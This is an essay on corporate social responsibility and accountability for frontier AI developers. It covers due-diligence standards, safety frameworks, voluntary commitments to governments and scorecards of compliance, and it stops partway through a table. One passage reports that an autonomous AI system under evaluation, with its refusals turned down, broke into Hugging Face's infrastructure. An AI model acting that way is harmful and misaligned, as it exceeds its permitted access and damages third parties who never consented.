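# Corporate social responsibility and accountability for AI capabilities

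## What corporate social responsibility means, and why AI capabilities test it

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is the idea that a company answers for its effects on society as well as for its profits. American businessmen took up the idea in the late nineteenth century, and its usual subjects are pollution, working conditions, bribery and charity. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now describe themselves in similar language, and Lévesque (2026) collects examples in *Public Good or Private Gain?*. Google DeepMind gives its mission as building AI "responsibly to benefit humanity". OpenAI's charter commits the company to a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to humanity's "long-term benefit". Making such large promises is much easier than working out how an outsider could tell whether a company had kept them,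 and what would happen to the company if it had not.

### What a company owes, from Bowen to the European Commission

The modern discussion starts with Howard Bowen, an American economist whose book *Social Responsibilities of the Businessman* came out in 1953. A federation of Protestant and Orthodox churches had commissioned it. Bowen asked what responsibilities society could reasonably expect a businessman to assume (Gond and Badih, 2025, *Making Better Uses of Classics?*). He answered that businessmen had a duty to follow policies "desirable in terms of the objectives and values of our society" (quoted in Caulkins, 2013, *President Howard Bowen & Corporate Social Responsibility*).

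That leaves open questions such as who decides what society values and what happens to a businessman who ignores it. Bowen went on to consider practical remedies, including different kinds of directors on company boards and "social audits" of a firm's conduct. Few later writers seem to have taken up these proposals. Gond and Badih reviewed 320 articles that cite the book and found that 65% used it as a historical landmark and that engagement with its arguments was mostly superficial.

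The economist Milton Friedman thought the doctrine of corporate social responsibility was a mistake. In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) starts from the premise that an executive's job is to act for the company's owners. An executive who cuts pollution further than the law requires and the company's own interest justifies does so at the expense of shareholders, customers or staff, through lower returns, higher prices or lower wages. In effect, the executive taxes those people and decides how to spend the proceeds. Taxing and spending are jobs for governments, which answer to voters, legislatures and courts, and nobody elected the executive. Friedman also had practical doubts. An executive who knows how to run a company has no special knowledge of how to stop inflation, and one who tries may lose customers to less scrupulous competitors. He also suspected that much of what companies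 called social responsibility was self-interest.

Friedman concluded that business should increase its profits, but he set limits that people who quote him tend to leave out. He wanted companies to stay within "the rules of the game", which meant competing "without deception or fraud". He expected executives to respect ethical custom as well as law. He also accepted that owners might set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital.

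The tax argument works well against an executive who gives the owners' money to a favourite cause. It works less well when the company itself causes the harm. Smoke from a dirty factory damages the neighbours' lungs, and they did not consent to that any more than the owners consented to the donation. Friedman would reply that a legislature should set the limit on smoke, which is a fair reply wherever one has done so.

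The management scholar Archie Carroll (1991), in *The Pyramid of Corporate Social Responsibility*, stacks four kinds of responsibility: economic at the base (make a profit), then legal (obey the law), then ethical (do what is right where no law applies), with philanthropic at the top (give something back). Baden objects that this order puts profit ahead of law and ethics. Baden surveyed 400 people from inside and outside business, found that they ranked the responsibilities very differently from Carroll, and proposed the order ethical, legal, economic, philanthropic. Because Carroll defines CSR by what society expects of companies, this evidence counts against his ranking, though a survey cannot settle what companies owe.

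The most useful definition of corporate social responsibility (CSR) here comes from the European Commission's *A renewed EU strategy 2011-14 for Corporate Social Responsibility* (2011), which calls it "the responsibility of enterprises for their impacts on society". In 2001 the Commission had described CSR as something companies do "on a voluntary basis". The new definition dropped the word "voluntary", and the strategy made obeying the law a precondition. It also says companies should have a process for "identifying, preventing and mitigating their possible adverse impacts", which for large companies means due diligence, a continuing search for the harm they may cause. The strategy still leaves companies to lead on CSR, with public authorities in support, and does not make it law.

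American business leaders also turned away from Friedman in 2019. According to McKinsey's *From there to here*, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, promising to run their companies for customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. That promise did not make the companies accountable to those groups.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

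Responsibility is a duty, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is accountability that a court or regulator enforces through penalties, damages or orders. A company can accept a lot of responsibility while facing little accountability and no liability.

The definition of accountability here comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens describes a relationship between an "actor" and a "forum", such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A ruined reputation counts as a consequence, but some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only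 volunteering information. For the same reason, Bovens does not treat transparency as accountability. A company can publish many documents without any particular person having the job of reading them and the standing to object.

Bovens sorts cases by asking who renders account, to whom, about what, and why the actor feels obliged to. Mashaw (2005), in *Structuring a "Dense Complexity"*, a study of American administrative law, has a longer list that adds the process, the standard of judgement and the effects of failing it. Five questions, adapted from the two lists, are enough for an AI company:

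1. **Who answers?** It might be the company, its chief executive or the engineer who approved a test. Friedman complained that only people can have responsibilities. Bovens describes the practical trouble as the "problem of many hands": so many people shape a decision that outsiders cannot find the one who made it.
2. **To whom?** Courts, regulators, investors, customers and the press all want different information and judge by different criteria.
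3. **For what?** A test, a release, a published claim and a decision to let staff use a model are all separate pieces of conduct.
4. **By what standard?** This could be a statute, common practice in the industry or the company's own written policy.
5. **With what consequence?** Possibilities run from a court order to a bad week in the newspapers.

Bovens's question about why the actor feels obliged does not have its own number, but it matters whenever a company answers only by choice, because the company can later choose to stop.

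Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump. The commitment is a voluntary public promise, meaning that no law obliged the companies to make it. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, give an internal team the power to ensure this happens, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board read the results. The agreement is fairly clear about who is responsible and for what. It is weaker on whom the companies answer to, since they choose their own auditors, and it contains very little on consequences. When reporters asked Trump whether the deal was binding, he answered, "I think it's morally binding," according to Alaska Native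 News' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*.

A voluntary promise may still expose a company to legal liability. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could punish a company that breaks a public promise.

Some evidence suggests that legal requirements change what companies attend to. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) compared AI developers' websites, technical documents and chatbots' answers, and concluded that the firms concentrate on the parts of responsibility that the law requires and neglect others, including accountability. The comparison covers what companies write, which is only a rough guide to what they do.

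### Why a capability is a hard case

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train some of the world's most capable AI models. A capability is something a model can do, whether or not its developer intends or permits it. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses to write code for a cyberattack may still be able to write it.

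Developers run capability evaluations to test what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as hacking or biology. A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said it will take further precautions. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking thresholds to precautions, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company planned a broad release but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

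Older kinds of CSR mostly deal with products already on sale or pollution already under way, but an AI capability can exist before there is any product or harm. In a joint statement that OpenAI published on December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, withheld their methods and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Before anyone had bought a product or suffered a loss, two private companies knew something important to everyone who uses a bank. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to suspend the research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies argued in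 their statement that slowing down would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Bovens's account of accountability fits AI capabilities awkwardly because it looks back at conduct, and a capability is not conduct. A developer can explain and justify its actions around the capability, such as which tests it ran, whom it let use the model, and when it told someone. The Commission's definition helps a little more, since "possible" adverse impacts include those that have not happened yet.

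The developer also usually measures its own model's capabilities. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, but nobody outside the company can buy an unreleased model. Ashootosh Chand, a partner at the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat, told Business Standard that developers are often best placed to understand their models, but that there is a tension when one organisation both builds a technology and certifies its safety. Both points seem right. Developers may be tempted to skew the results in either direction. A score above a threshold brings delay and expense, which gives them a reason to find a low one, but an alarming score can also advertise a powerful product.

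Evaluating an AI model can also harm a company that has no part in the test, as happened to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure, carrying out thousands of actions. Business Standard reports that Hugging Face's investigation led to OpenAI. OpenAI had been evaluating models for hacking ability, with their usual refusals turned down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner.

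Friedman's case for leaving companies alone conflicts with his own premises here. His ideal market rests on voluntary cooperation, where anyone who does not benefit can stay out, but Hugging Face had no such choice. His tax argument also applies to the developer, because a company that picks its own threshold is deciding, without being elected, how much risk strangers will bear. A developer might reply that legislatures are too slow for this technology, but Friedman considered the argument that a problem was too urgent for politics and rejected it on principle. Applied consistently, his view seems to call for law here. Until that law exists, his ban on deception would at least apply to a company that advertises a safety framework and ignores it.

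### The example company

A fictional frontier developer, with made-up figures, will make the practical questions easier to follow. It earns $20 billion a year in revenue, sells access to one model, and has a stronger one that it has not released. Its staff already use the stronger model in their work, a practice known as internal deployment.

The company tests both models on 100 pieces of software, each with a known flaw, and counts how many of the flaws each model can write a working attack for. The public model succeeds on 20 and the unreleased model on 60. The company's safety framework requires stronger precautions before anyone, including staff, uses a model that scores above 50.

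So the unreleased model is over the threshold. Unless the stronger precautions were in place, staff should not be using it, and the company has broken its own policy without selling the model or injuring anybody. Outsiders see only the released product, which scores 20.

The fourth of the five questions has the best answer, because the company wrote down a number and a rule. The company has to answer for its decision to let staff use the model, since the score alone is not misconduct. Who made that decision is uncertain. It could have been the head of research, the head of security or the chief executive, or staff could have started using the model without anyone quite deciding that they should. It is also unclear whom the company answers to, since no customer has bought the model and people who do not know that it exists cannot ask about it. In the case as described, the company faces no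 consequence, and nothing stops it from raising its threshold to 70 next week.

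## Working out what a developer is responsible for

Governments have been telling multinational companies what they expect of them for fifty years, so a developer working out its responsibilities to the public has existing standards to start from. The main international standards include a test of how closely a company is involved in a harm, a test of how bad the harm is, and a six-step procedure, called due diligence, for applying both. They contain very little about models that can hack.

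### The standards

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* date from 2011 and apply to every company, whatever its size or industry. A company should avoid infringing people's human rights and deal with any harm it is involved in, even where the local government fails to do its part. Good works do not offset this responsibility, so a developer that funds cancer research is still responsible for any harm its model does to a hospital's computers. Under the principles, companies should "know and show" that they respect rights, which in practice means having a public policy, a due diligence process and a way of putting harm right. This responsibility is separate from legal liability, which the principles leave mostly to national law.

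The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has broader *Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* (2023), which cover pollution, bribery, consumers, tax and technology as well as human rights. Governments adopted them in 1976 and last revised them in June 2023. The technology chapter changed most, according to the OECD's *Recoding our understanding of responsible business conduct* (2023). Companies should now carry out due diligence when they develop, sell or license technology, and should look at how customers use their products. Observing the Guidelines is "voluntary and not legally enforceable", though governments that sign up make a binding commitment to promote them. Marian Ingrams, in *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines sets Stronger Standards for Companies*, welcomed most of the changes but thought the revised standards for governments were too weak.

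The OECD applied the Guidelines to AI in guidance issued on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance is for firms that supply AI developers with data, chips or money, for the developers themselves, and for ordinary businesses that use AI. Like the Guidelines, it is voluntary.

ISO 26000, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2010, is the least useful of the four here. It defines social responsibility much as the European Commission defines CSR, but it contains only recommendations, so a company cannot be certified as meeting it. In its AI guidance, the OECD refers companies to newer ISO standards on risk and on managing AI systems.

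The word "risk" has different meanings in these texts. The OECD uses it to mean the likelihood of harm to people, the environment or society. Many companies keep a list of risks to the company, and ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, counts opportunities as well as threats. If thieves copied the example company's unreleased model, its finance department would worry about losing the company's lead over competitors, while the risk in the OECD's sense would be the harm the thieves could do to other people's computers.

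### Involvement and severity

For both the United Nations and the OECD, what a company has to do about a harm depends on how it is involved.

- A company **causes** a harm when its own activity does the damage. It should stop and repair the damage. OpenAI's part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face looks like this, since the hacking came out of OpenAI's own test and no customer stood in between.
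- A company **contributes** to a harm when it does the damage together with others, or when it makes it easier or more tempting for someone else to do it. The contribution has to be substantial. The company should end its own part, help to repair the damage, and use its leverage, meaning its power to change the other party's behaviour.
- A company is **directly linked** to a harm when it has not contributed, but a business partner does damage that involves its products or operations. It should use its leverage but does not have to provide the remedy itself.

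Most disputes about AI will probably be over whether a company contributed to a harm or was only directly linked to it. The OECD illustrates the difference with two invented cases. In the first, Company X sells software that monitors workers and flags those who speak badly of their employer, and a customer uses it to help decide which suspected union organisers to dismiss. Company X has contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to do harm, the design lacked safeguards and the customer had a record of unlawful union busting. In the second, an academic institution gets the same software for a productivity study, then also uses it to monitor its own employees without their informed consent. Company X has not contributed, because the stated use was harmless and nothing marked the customer as risky.

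A company's responsibility can change over time. A company that buys data from an abusive supplier starts out directly linked to the abuse. If it keeps buying and does nothing to address the abuse, it may become a contributor.

The other test measures severity by scale, scope and irremediability. Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is how many people it reaches, and irremediability is how hard it is to restore the victims to their earlier position. The OECD illustrates scale with an AI system that determines the length of criminal sentences, scope with a biased welfare system that cancels aid to thousands of families, and irremediability with a chatbot that recommends self-harm. It ranks risks by severity and likelihood together, while the United Nations emphasizes severity. A company that cannot do everything at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make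 irreversible.

### The example company, step by step

Staff at the example company already use an unreleased model that scores 60 on the company's hacking test, above the threshold of 50 in its safety framework. The company's public model scores 20. The OECD describes its six steps as simultaneous and repeating, but taking them in order makes it easier to see what they produce.

Step 1 puts responsibility into the company's policies and management. The OECD suggests making senior managers responsible for AI due diligence, giving the board a wider oversight role and setting thresholds that trigger a closer look. The example company has a threshold, but nobody clearly decided that staff could use a model above it. This step should therefore produce a page naming one person, perhaps the head of security, who must sign off before such use begins, and a channel for staff to report use that nobody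 signed off.

In step 2 the company identifies the harms it might be involved in and ranks them. This includes harms from unreleased models, because the OECD tells companies to consider risks during development too, and gives "model theft, and misuse from internal use" as examples. The OECD also wants companies to test their measuring tools. This matters because a test built on known flaws measures whether a model can write an attack once somebody has found the weakness, but not whether it can find new weaknesses, which might be the more dangerous skill. The step should produce a table like this one, though the entries are judgements that a real company would have to defend.

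| What could happen | Involvement | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unreleased model breaks into another firm's systems during staff use | Causes | Serious for one victim, mostly repairable | Has happened elsewhere |
| Thieves copy the unreleased model and attack hospitals with it | Contributes, if security was weak | Many victims, some deaths | Unknown |
| A business customer with a record of hacking uses the public model against a rival | Contributes | Few victims, mostly financial loss | Fairly likely |
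| A reputable security firm misuses the public model against its own client | Directly linked | Few victims, mostly financial loss | Low |

Step 3 is to stop, prevent or reduce the harm. The OECD advises a company to cease development and deployment when significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already occurring. A score of 60 on a test arguably shows neither, so the OECD's advice would not clearly require the example company to stop staff using the model, but the company's own framework does. This step should produce a written order suspending internal use, a list of the precautions that must be in place before it resumes, and tighter security around the model. For customers of the public model, the OECD suggests measures such as identity checks, limits on how much a user can generate, and refusing particular users.

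In step 4, the company checks whether these measures work. A log of who used the unreleased model and when would show whether the suspension held. The company could also pay testers to try to get round the new safeguards and count how often they succeed. That count would not measure the model's underlying capability, which is still 60, so the company should not report it as a drop in capability.

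Step 5 is communication. The United Nations asks companies to share enough information for others to judge whether their response was adequate, without putting anyone at risk or breaching legitimate commercial secrecy. The example company could disclose that an unreleased model had crossed its threshold, the dates when staff used it without the required precautions, and the precautions it then added. It could keep the attacks secret.

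Step 6 is remedy. Nobody has suffered a loss yet, so for now the developer only prepares by giving outsiders a way to complain, assigning someone to answer them, and setting aside money for repairs. For actual victims, the OECD lists options that include restoring their position, compensation, an apology, and guarantees that the harm will not happen again, which can extend to shutting the system down.

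### Where the standards fit badly

Due diligence, which the OECD calls "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement", works well for harms that recur. A company can learn from this year's leaks how to have fewer next year, but it cannot learn this way from a catastrophe that happens only once.

Ranking the risks is also difficult. Suppose the example company thinks the public model has a one in ten chance each year of exposing 1,000 people's records, an average of 100 victims a year. A stolen model that shut down hospitals and payment systems might affect 10 million people. The theft should come first if its yearly chance is one in a thousand, which gives an average of 10,000 victims, but not if it is one in a million, which gives an average of 10. The two risks are equal at one in 100,000, and there is no record of past cases that would show whether the real chance is above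 or below that.

Ranking harms by severity alone avoids having to estimate how likely each one is, but it places any sufficiently severe hypothetical harm above every harm that is already happening. The OECD asks companies to show that they are considering and monitoring both unlikely severe risks and likely minor ones, and to act on whichever they consider most significant at the time. This seems sensible, but it leaves the decision to companies that may have a commercial interest in the answer.

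The second difficulty is that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. The United Nations says the purpose of assessment is to understand "specific impacts on specific people", and it wants companies to consult those people. A mining company can visit the village downstream, but the future victims of a hacking model could be anyone with a bank account. When companies can't consult the people affected, the standards allow them to consult credible independent experts instead. For hacking there are quite good stand-ins, such as hospital security staff and the volunteers who maintain widely used software. They can describe what an attack would do to them, but nobody has authorised them to accept a risk for everybody else.

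Due diligence is harder for a developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer. The OECD's definition of deployment covers this case, as it includes distributing open-source software. But its main suggestion for keeping leverage after a sale is to restrict the services a product depends on, such as updates, customer support and servers, and someone running a downloaded model needs none of these. Another of its remedies, suspending the model, is impossible once copies are on other people's machines. In its commentary on the revised Guidelines, the OECD (2023) accepts that companies may lose influence over a product once they have sold it, and says that preventive effort may then matter most before and at the point of sale. A developer that releases weights therefore has to do nearly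 all of its due diligence before the release, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

The OECD does not generally count individual consumers as business relationships. If a private subscriber uses the example company's public model to attack a clinic, the company is therefore either a contributor to the harm or, under these standards, probably not involved at all. The milder category of being directly linked to the harm, which carries a duty to use leverage, generally does not apply to individual consumers, who make up most of a chatbot company's users.

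The developer's responsibility then depends on whether its contribution was substantial. The OECD's definition excludes only "minor or trivial contributions", and the OECD expects companies to plan for misuse they could reasonably foresee. A developer would probably argue that the attacker could have got the same help from a free model. That argument would have some force if a free model also scored 20, but much less if the best free model scored 5. The standards do not settle whether such a comparison counts, and a developer that wants to rely on it should at least have measured the alternatives before the attack.

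### What companies do with the standards

Google, Meta and Microsoft have all published human rights policies that refer to the Guiding Principles. Published assessments of particular products are rarer and can arrive late. Meta, then called Facebook, released an assessment of its role in Myanmar in November 2018, more than a year after the army began its campaign against the Rohingya minority. People had used the platform to spread hatred during that campaign. The report, which the company commissioned from the consultancy BSR, did criticise it, and that has some value, but it examined a harm that had already happened.

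Frontier developers mostly rely on their safety frameworks for dangerous capabilities, and these do part of what due diligence requires. The OECD says existing AI risk frameworks cover two other parts less thoroughly: consulting the people affected and providing a remedy. The example company's framework contains a number and a rule about precautions, but nothing about whom to consult beforehand or compensate afterwards.

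The OECD reports that investors contacted 44 of the 150 technology companies in the digital benchmark of the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on their social performance. The investors focused on companies without public AI principles. By the benchmark's 2023 edition, 14 more companies had announced principles, bringing the total to 47, or 31%. The OECD credits the investors with helping, and they may well have, but ChatGPT came out in the same period and gave technology companies another reason to publish something about AI. The count also doesn't show whether companies follow their principles.

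Companies disclose more about their AI principles than about the people their AI affects. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) reviewed corporate disclosures and found that 30% of the sample reported risks and opportunities from customers' use of AI, and 10% described concerns stakeholders had raised.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016, has tried to make assessment easier. In May 2026 it published a draft Corporate AI Risk Assessment Framework, which it introduces in *Moving from Theory to Action in AI Risk Management*. The draft is for boards, senior executives and staff in areas such as compliance and investor relations, and investors can use it to decide what to ask companies. It lists the issues a company should examine, across the whole company and its suppliers and customers, but leaves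 the process for managing them to other frameworks, including the OECD's. A companion draft from July covers what to include in financial and sustainability reports.

Such a list could help a bank or a retailer that doesn't know where to begin, but it would help the example company less. Partnership on AI intends the framework for whole companies, not individual AI systems, and the example company's problem is one model that scores 60. Its executives could discuss every topic on the list in good faith without mentioning that model. The post also presents AI risk largely as business risk, such as disrupted operations, liability and lost trust, though it mentions harm to people and society too. An unreleased model that threatens strangers may not look like much of a business risk while nobody outside the company knows about it.

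### Taking a complaint to a government

Unlike most voluntary standards, the OECD Guidelines require every government that adheres to them to set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints. According to the *OECD Guidelines* page of OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that monitors how the Guidelines work, the text binds the governments that sign it but not companies.

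Any person or organisation can bring a case about a company's conduct anywhere in the world to the office in a country where the company operates or is based. The OECD explains that the office then offers conciliation or mediation. When the case ends, the office must issue a final statement and may add recommendations. This makes it a forum in Bovens's terms, because it has the standing to ask questions and a duty to report publicly on the case.

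The procedure is weak. It depends on consent, so a company can decline to take part. The office cannot fine the company, award damages or order it to withdraw a model, so any pressure it exerts comes from publicity. Publicity might trouble a company that sells to governments or is about to sell shares. Very few customers read the office's statements, though, and publicity would matter less to a company whose customers do not.

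A further obstacle is that outsiders have never heard of the example company's model, so they cannot complain about it. Staff do know about it, and the OECD Guidelines ask companies not to punish workers who report, in good faith, practices that break the law, the Guidelines or "the enterprise's policies". This would cover a researcher who told management, or a competent public authority where appropriate, that colleagues were using a model above the company's own threshold, even if no law required the threshold. If the company dismissed the researcher anyway, the researcher could also complain about that to a National Contact Point, which could criticise the dismissal but could not reverse it.

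The United Nations also asks companies to run their own complaint channels, which should be accessible, predictable and fair, among other things. Accessibility is the hardest of these to achieve for AI, because the victim of a cyberattack rarely knows who attacked, let alone which model wrote the code. A complaints page on a developer's website will therefore mostly reach people who already know that the developer was involved.

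### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when companies talk about responsibility to look good or put off regulation, without changing what they do. Friedman suspected something similar of CSR in 1970. The human rights group Manushya Foundation accuses AI companies of it, contrasting their public talk of responsible AI with the treatment of their subcontractors' workers, who have filed labour complaints in Kenyan courts and lost their jobs for trying to unionise. It also objects that the OECD's AI guidance leaves out part of the supply chain, and it warns that due diligence could become "yet another PR tool".

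The OECD's AI guidance leaves out the mining and manufacturing behind AI hardware because the OECD has separate guidance on them, but it does cover the workers who label training data. This partly answers the complaint about supply chains, though a company that cares more about its reputation than its conduct could still cite the AI guidance and ignore the separate guidance.

OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* makes the more serious objection that the guidance fails to identify the many human and environmental risks of AI. The OECD says it avoided tying the guidance to particular risks so that it would not go out of date. That is reasonable in a field that moves this fast, but it leaves each company to decide which risks are its own. The guidance does include a short list of high-risk uses taken from other frameworks. The list includes nuclear and biological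 weapons but has no entry for hacking, which several developers now treat as one of their main dangers. OECD Watch still thinks the guidance is useful because it directs companies towards the most significant harms they are involved in.

Defenders of voluntary standards have some good replies. One is that motives matter less than conduct. The OECD tells companies that a reputation for responsibility can attract investors and customers, and a model secured for that reason is still secure. A published policy gives outsiders something to hold the company to, such as the example company's threshold of 50. Voluntary standards can also become law, and the OECD reports that legislators are increasingly making due diligence a legal requirement.

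These replies work only where outsiders can see a company's conduct. An outsider who reads the example company's framework sees a careful policy with a threshold and precautions, and would probably think better of the company. The framework would read the same if staff had never used the unreleased model. Critics are therefore right that the document alone deserves very little credit, but the company may have written it sincerely and then failed to follow it because of a deadline.

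Better evidence would be an occasion when the company gave something up to follow the policy, such as by delaying a release or turning away a customer. Due diligence should leave records of such occasions, since step 3 produces orders to stop and step 4 produces logs of whether people obeyed them. The example company currently has no signed order suspending the model in the week it scored 60. If it could show an auditor one, the charge of ethics washing would be hard to sustain.

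## Writing commitments that can be checked, and grading existing ones

A promise is checkable if an outsider with access to the right records could tell whether the company had kept it. The example company's framework contains one such promise, because a model either scores above 50 on the hacking test or it doesn't. Most of the many promises AI companies have made to governments since 2023 are harder to check.

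### What companies have promised governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House under President Biden. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies promised to:

1. have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
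2. work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and other companies;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them;
7. prioritise research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
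8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The example company could keep all eight promises without telling anyone that its unreleased model scored 60, because the detailed wording requires red-teaming and reports only for public releases. The company would still have to protect the unreleased model's weights. It would also have to "work toward" sharing information, but that duty is very weak, and joining an industry forum might satisfy it.

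The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are easier to check. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each also promised to set thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. The full text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes the useful sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." It also uses the phrase "as appropriate" four times, for example to qualify the promise to assess risks during training. Companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons.

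Because the Seoul promise had a deadline and required a public document, outsiders could count the companies that missed it. Four more companies signed after the summit, bringing the total to 20. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 had not published a framework by November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. The commitments set no consequence for failing to publish.

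In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, wrote a code of conduct for AI developers during what it called the Hiroshima process. It then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who followed the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that organisations have been able to file reports on their own practices in a standard format since February 2025. The first round produced 25 reports. By 19 November 2026 the OECD had listed another 35 for that year, including reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school. The OECD publishes the reports in full but does not review or verify them.

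A standard format at least makes companies' answers easier to compare. The OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of the framework in May, and more than 50 organisations pledged to report under it, but the pledge had no firm deadline. Mistral AI, a French developer, made the pledge but had no report on the list by 19 November. It has not broken its promise, and it is hard to see how it could without a deadline.

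Later pledges have mostly been vaguer. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, companies promised to improve understanding of how people use AI and to evaluate models in more languages, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Time noted that the commitments made no overt mention of earlier summits' work on AI risks. In December 2026 King Charles III unveiled ten principles that representatives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Nvidia had helped to develop. According to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), one of them is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", which is too vague for anyone to prove that a company had broken it.

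The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is better in one respect, because it provides for outside auditors. But as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, it does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test, and no federal agency supervises it. The auditors report to a committee of each company's own board, so the public may never learn what they found. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* concludes that the four commitments do not appear to go much further than frontier developers had already promised.

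### What the published safety frameworks share

The frameworks that companies published after Seoul are longer and more specific than any of these pledges. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the 12 frameworks that existed in December 2025. It identifies nine recurring elements, and six of the frameworks contain all nine.

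All 12 frameworks describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updating the framework. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specify when the company would halt a release, and nine specify when it will run its tests. Eight specify when the company would halt development, and the other four do not, though they do include a procedure for changing the framework. Seven commit the company to capability elicitation, which means trying hard enough in a test to bring out everything the model can do.

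Two frameworks can contain the same element but promise very different things. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. Amazon says its developers will apply "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold. xAI describes thresholds and measurements that it "may utilize", so it could ignore all of them and still comply with its framework.

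SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the same 12 companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria and gave scores from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for how well it defined the risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

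Those scores are very low, but the standard is demanding. Aviation has had decades to develop its rules, and SaferAI chose the criteria itself. Comparing the companies with each other is fairer. A framework that combined their best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

### Scoring the White House commitments

A framework can score well even if the company ignores it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what companies had done about their 2023 promises.

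The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping as close as possible to the original wording. For example, they split the promise to protect weights into questions about cybersecurity, detecting disloyal staff and restricting access to people who need it. They answered every question for each of the 16 companies, using only information the companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024. For questions about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship. Two researchers independently scored every answer, and the whole team settled disagreements.

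OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), and the average was 53%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, Amazon and Meta 66.7% each, and IBM 53.3%. Eight others scored between about 37% and 50%. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, but it had signed a year after the first group and had only about five months to publish anything before the cut-off.

The averages for each commitment differ even more:

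| Commitment | Yes-or-no questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on social risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

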